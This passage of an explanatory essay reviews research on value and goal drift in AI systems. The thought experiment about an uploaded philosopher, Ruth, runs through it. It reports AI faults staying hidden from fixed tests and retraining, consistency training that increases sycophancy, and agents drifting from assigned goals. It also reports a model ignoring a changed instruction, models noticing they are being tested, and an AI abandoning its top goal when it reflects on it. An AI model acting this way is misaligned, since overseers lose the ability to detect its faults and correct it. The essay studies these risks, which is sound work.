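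Another essay, *Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog, describes how developers might train such an AI. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if people can recognize better philosophy than they can write. It resembles the chain in which each version of Ruth approves the next, and it has a similar weakness. If the graders at one level mistake fluent writing for insight, they will train fluent successors who make the same mistake. The essay also concedes that equally skilled philosophers might reach different views, for example as an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian.

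The same essay reports a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, such as how much to trust intuitions or prefer simple theories. They would find out which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and put the moral questions to the AIs that use those rules. This gives the developers an outside standard for the AIs' reasoning but not for their values, since an AI that didn't care about suffering could still forecast elections well. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes that good moral answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

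Carlsmith wants AIs to have a smaller role. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AIs will have to extend human concepts to situations nobody has faced, and should do so in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of this, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. For example, there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still want the AI to do it their way.

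He would rather aim mainly for AIs that follow instructions and help civilization think than for an AI that people trust to reflect and change itself without limit. These AIs would still need good judgment about what counts as manipulation. For example, if Ruth's verdict on a plan depends on how an assistant describes it, asking her won't settle which description the assistant should use.

### What happens when developers keep changing the AI

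Developers will probably change an AI that deliberates for a long time by training it on new subjects, fixing its faults and replacing it with better versions. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the alignment drift hypothesis that an AI tends to become misaligned if people modify it repeatedly and screen the results with fixed, unreliable tests. A misaligned AI has aims that its developers didn't intend.

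An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a test reveals a fault, and each attempted repair has a 30% chance of removing it, a 10% chance of hiding it from the test and a 60% chance of doing neither. The developers try again until the model passes. A quarter of the models that pass will still have the fault, because hiding accounts for 10 of every 40 attempts that produce a pass. After ten such repairs to different faults, there is a 94% chance that at least one fault remains hidden. If a better test cut the chance of hiding a fault to 1%, that chance would fall to 28%. Later training might also remove a hidden fault by luck, so the faults needn't accumulate forever.

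Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored a related process in a simulation without any language models. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs. A belief has a true value, which is how much good it does, and a test score, which is how good it looks to an evaluator. AIs with better scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but scores well. If ρ is the correlation between true value and test score, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is:

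1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when the test is worthless (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and 0% when the test is perfect. With a worthless test, selection raised the average share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. Selecting more aggressively mostly made the population settle sooner and barely changed where it ended up.

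In this version, the average true value with a worthless test stayed close to zero, so selection failed to improve the population but did not make it steadily more harmful. The results were worse when Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which was harmful but scored as well as the best. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Part of the increase may come from how he counts deceptive beliefs, since the other clusters can also contain harmful beliefs that score well. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when he combined random changes to beliefs with a better evaluator and updated test questions. The simulation therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about fixed tests, but it can't show how often modifying a real model does harm.

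Experiments on real models show that retraining can hide misalignment from a standard test without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to write insecure code, which also made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To repair them, the researchers then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. One repaired GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled the original coding task.

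Screening the training material may not help much either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned teacher models guided the training of student models on answers the students wrote themselves. Another AI removed the 15% to 20% of answers that it judged incoherent or misaligned. The students still gave misaligned answers 34% to 40% of the time, within one percentage point of the rate without screening. This is a problem for the escalating ladder if a teacher can pass on its faults through answers that look fine to a judge.

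Ordinary training can also weaken good behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared sets of 3,000 training examples. Models kept 62% to 72% of their measured alignment after training on the examples that pushed them hardest to change, and 83% to 88% after training on examples that pushed them moderately. If an AI kept 88% of its alignment in each round of study and the losses compounded, it would have 28% left after ten rounds. Nobody has shown that the losses compound this way, but an AI deliberator might have to learn far more than ten new subjects.

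Developers might try to stabilize a model by training it to agree with itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several ways to do this on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Some methods reduced cheating on tasks for a better score in about 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, more often than it reduced it. Training that makes an AI more consistent can therefore also strengthen a fault it already has, which matters if AIs must have stable preferences before people rely on them.

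### Does long work make an AI question its goal?

An AI's values might also change because it is good at planning. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, argue that long tasks require "stepping back", which means giving up an approach that isn't working and returning to the goal behind it. Suppose an AI helping the engineers with Ruth's question tries to find out whether insects suffer. It reviews the experiments on insects, starting by translating a Japanese paper. If the translation goes badly, it should consider whether it needs that paper, and if none of the experiments are any use, whether there is a better way to find out about insects.

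Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should reconsider a goal when making a fresh plan from that point, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that reconsiders sooner wastes time arriving at the same plan again, while one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it would drop if it thought about it.

This rule is dangerous because it applies to the highest goal as well as the lowest. Suppose the AI helps the engineers only because it has never asked itself why it should, and would stop if it did ask. Under the rule, it ought to ask, since the answer would change what it does next. Such an AI's alignment isn't reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would not preserve it if it examined itself and had the choice. The better the AI gets at noticing bad plans, the more likely it is to ask this question.

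People are a partial counterexample, because they can notice in seconds that they are doing a sum the wrong way, yet stay for years in a career that doesn't serve their aims. So an agent may be able to do a lot of useful work without often questioning its highest goals. But attempts at difficult research fail outright much more often than most careers do, and repeated failure gives an AI, or Ruth, more reason to question the whole project.

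Lucassen and colleagues ran three small tests on models that are now very old:

- They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, which was the wrong method for those equations. GPT-4 tended to change method at about the time it would have recommended a change if someone had interrupted it to ask. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.
- They let four models choose repeatedly between three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. None of them reliably settled on the best lever, and there was no clear trend among the newer models.
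- They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank cards from the game Dominion in pairs, and looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer of them. When the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, and GPT-3.5 did not.

Fewer contradictions in the card results may mean that better models are approaching a stable set of preferences that leaves people in control, or that better models will eventually resist correction. GPT-4 readily removed contradictions, which suggests that it would revise a preference once it examined it, but revising opinions about cards is a much smaller change than giving up on helping people. Larger studies of AI agents since then have mostly measured whether a model keeps an assigned goal under pressure, not whether it would keep the goal after thinking about why it has it.

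### Lost instructions, changed personas and changed values

Researchers use "drift" for several different faults in language models. Suppose the engineers tell a model to protect animals even when this is expensive, and after a long session it produces a plan that ignores them. The model may have lost track of the instruction, in which case a reminder should fix the plan. It may have slipped into a different persona, such as a cynical businessman, in which case a new conversation should bring back its usual character. If it still gives animals too little weight in a new conversation that includes the instruction, its values may have changed, which is the only one of these faults that resembles value drift in Ruth.

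*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can drift from its goal. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent is working with. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but loses track of what it applies to. For example, it might remember that it must protect the octopuses in one particular bay but protect the wrong bay. Restating the goal would help with commitment drift but not with binding drift.

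It is also hard to tell when a change of course is a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard test for goal drift. An agent may take the same action whether it has properly changed its priorities because of new intelligence or has misread its commander's intention. The engineers had the same difficulty with Ruth and the novel.

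### Do agents keep their goals?

Arike and colleagues tested whether AI agents drift from goals given in their instructions. Each agent managed a fictional company's investments and was instructed either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal but never directly told it to switch. The researchers compared what it bought with what the same model bought without this pressure, and scored drift from 0 to 1.

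The four models, all from 2024, drifted a lot when their instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The most persuasive messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how higher profits would help pensioners. The same approach might work on Ruth, because a manipulator who knows that she hates suffering can present almost any plan as a way to reduce it.

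In a harder version, the agents first had to pursue profit so that they could lower emissions later, then switch back to lowering emissions on their own. Arike and colleagues designed this to look for early signs of an AI adopting a means as an end, as Ruth did with her archive. The longer the agents pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The agents were generally worse at selling shares they should no longer own than at avoiding new ones.

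The agents may have drifted because the original goal was far back in the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies that support a version of this idea, in which the growing conversation gradually outweighs the instructions. Arike and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the other messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, the agents drifted more. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

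Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models with 10 runs per experiment. They measured drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model's score stayed at essentially zero except that of the old GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had the newer models continue for 10 steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions.

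| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over from the drifted agent | After a change to its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | No drift | Returned to the right goal | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | No drift | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Followed the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | No drift | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually followed the new goal |
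| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | No drift | Continued the drift | Followed the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept pursuing the old goal after its instructions changed. The model was ignoring a correction, though the same behavior would look like admirable stability if the old goal were right. How well a model prioritized its original instructions over a user's contrary request was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

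The handover result is the most relevant to Ruth, because it resembles a relay in which each copy reads the last one's notes. An agent that did well on its own often copied its predecessor's mistake, even with the correct goal stated at the top of the page. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones, most models recovered from a bad handover. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models did better there because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. In both settings the agents had only two goals to choose between and the right one was fairly clear, which is rarely true in moral philosophy.

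Asking an agent what its goal is gives useful but incomplete evidence of drift. In the earlier study, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal at the end. But some of the newer models stated the right goal and still failed to sell shares that didn't fit it.

### Does a model's character change in a long conversation?

How far a model drifts depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. The researchers had an AI play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each type of subject. All three models tested stayed close to the assistant persona when they discussed code or helped with writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI abilities and self-awareness.

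This is awkward for anyone who wants to use a model as a philosopher. Questions about the model's own mind may be riskier than questions about insects, and an AI that deliberates about the future will eventually have to consider what AIs are and what people owe them. The researchers measured changes in persona, not values, so a model that had moved along this axis might still judge cruelty the same way.

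A group of models may not be steadier than one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues, in which telling the personas in a group to debate made them less stable. The engineers had hoped that disagreement would protect Ruth's colleagues from drifting together. The paper also discusses the view that developers never fully define the assistant's character, so a model fills the gaps from its training. Without a human in the conversation, the model may settle into the character its training reinforced most.

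*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models in conversations on personal subjects and found that larger ones changed more. Giving a model a persona didn't reliably keep it steadier. In the investment tests, by contrast, more capable models were generally better at returning to their goals. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they are a reason not to treat a steady goal as evidence of a steady character.

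### What carries over to human deliberators?

The dangers of selection and inheritance carry over best to uploads, because they depend little on how a mind works. If the engineers interview many copies of Ruth every century and continue with the ones who give the best answers, they are selecting with an imperfect test, as in Eicher's simulation. If they never change the questions, they may end up with the copies who are best at interviews. A newly started copy of Ruth who reads a long record of confident mistakes may continue them, as several models did.

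The way a model loses an instruction during a long conversation applies much less well to Ruth. Her love for her sister isn't stored as text she read earlier, so it can't fade just because she has read a lot since. Ruth's brain also changes whenever she talks to somebody, whereas a conversation doesn't change a language model's underlying program unless developers use it for training, so starting a new conversation removes the effects of the last one. Further training is a closer comparison for her, and the engineers may learn more from the studies of repeated modification than from the studies of long conversations. Even that comparison is loose, because she can read an argument and decide not to believe it.

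Researchers can run experiments on a model that would be cruel or impossible with a person, such as restarting it thousands of times, replacing its memories of its own work with random strings, and measuring its internal activity as its persona changes. But copies of one model share its faults, so even a thousand runs may reveal very little about other models. Models can also detect that they are being tested, as Menon and colleagues saw in some of their transcripts.

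The measurements also cover very short periods. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly 75,000 words of English, which Ruth could read in about five hours. A model's character comes from the writing of millions of people and from later training by its developers, whereas Ruth's comes from seventy years of her own life. Nobody knows how to convert a model's rate of drift into a rate for Ruth. If an AI kept its values through the equivalent of a thousand years, the engineers would have a good reason to consider using it, but they would still know very little about how Ruth would have changed.
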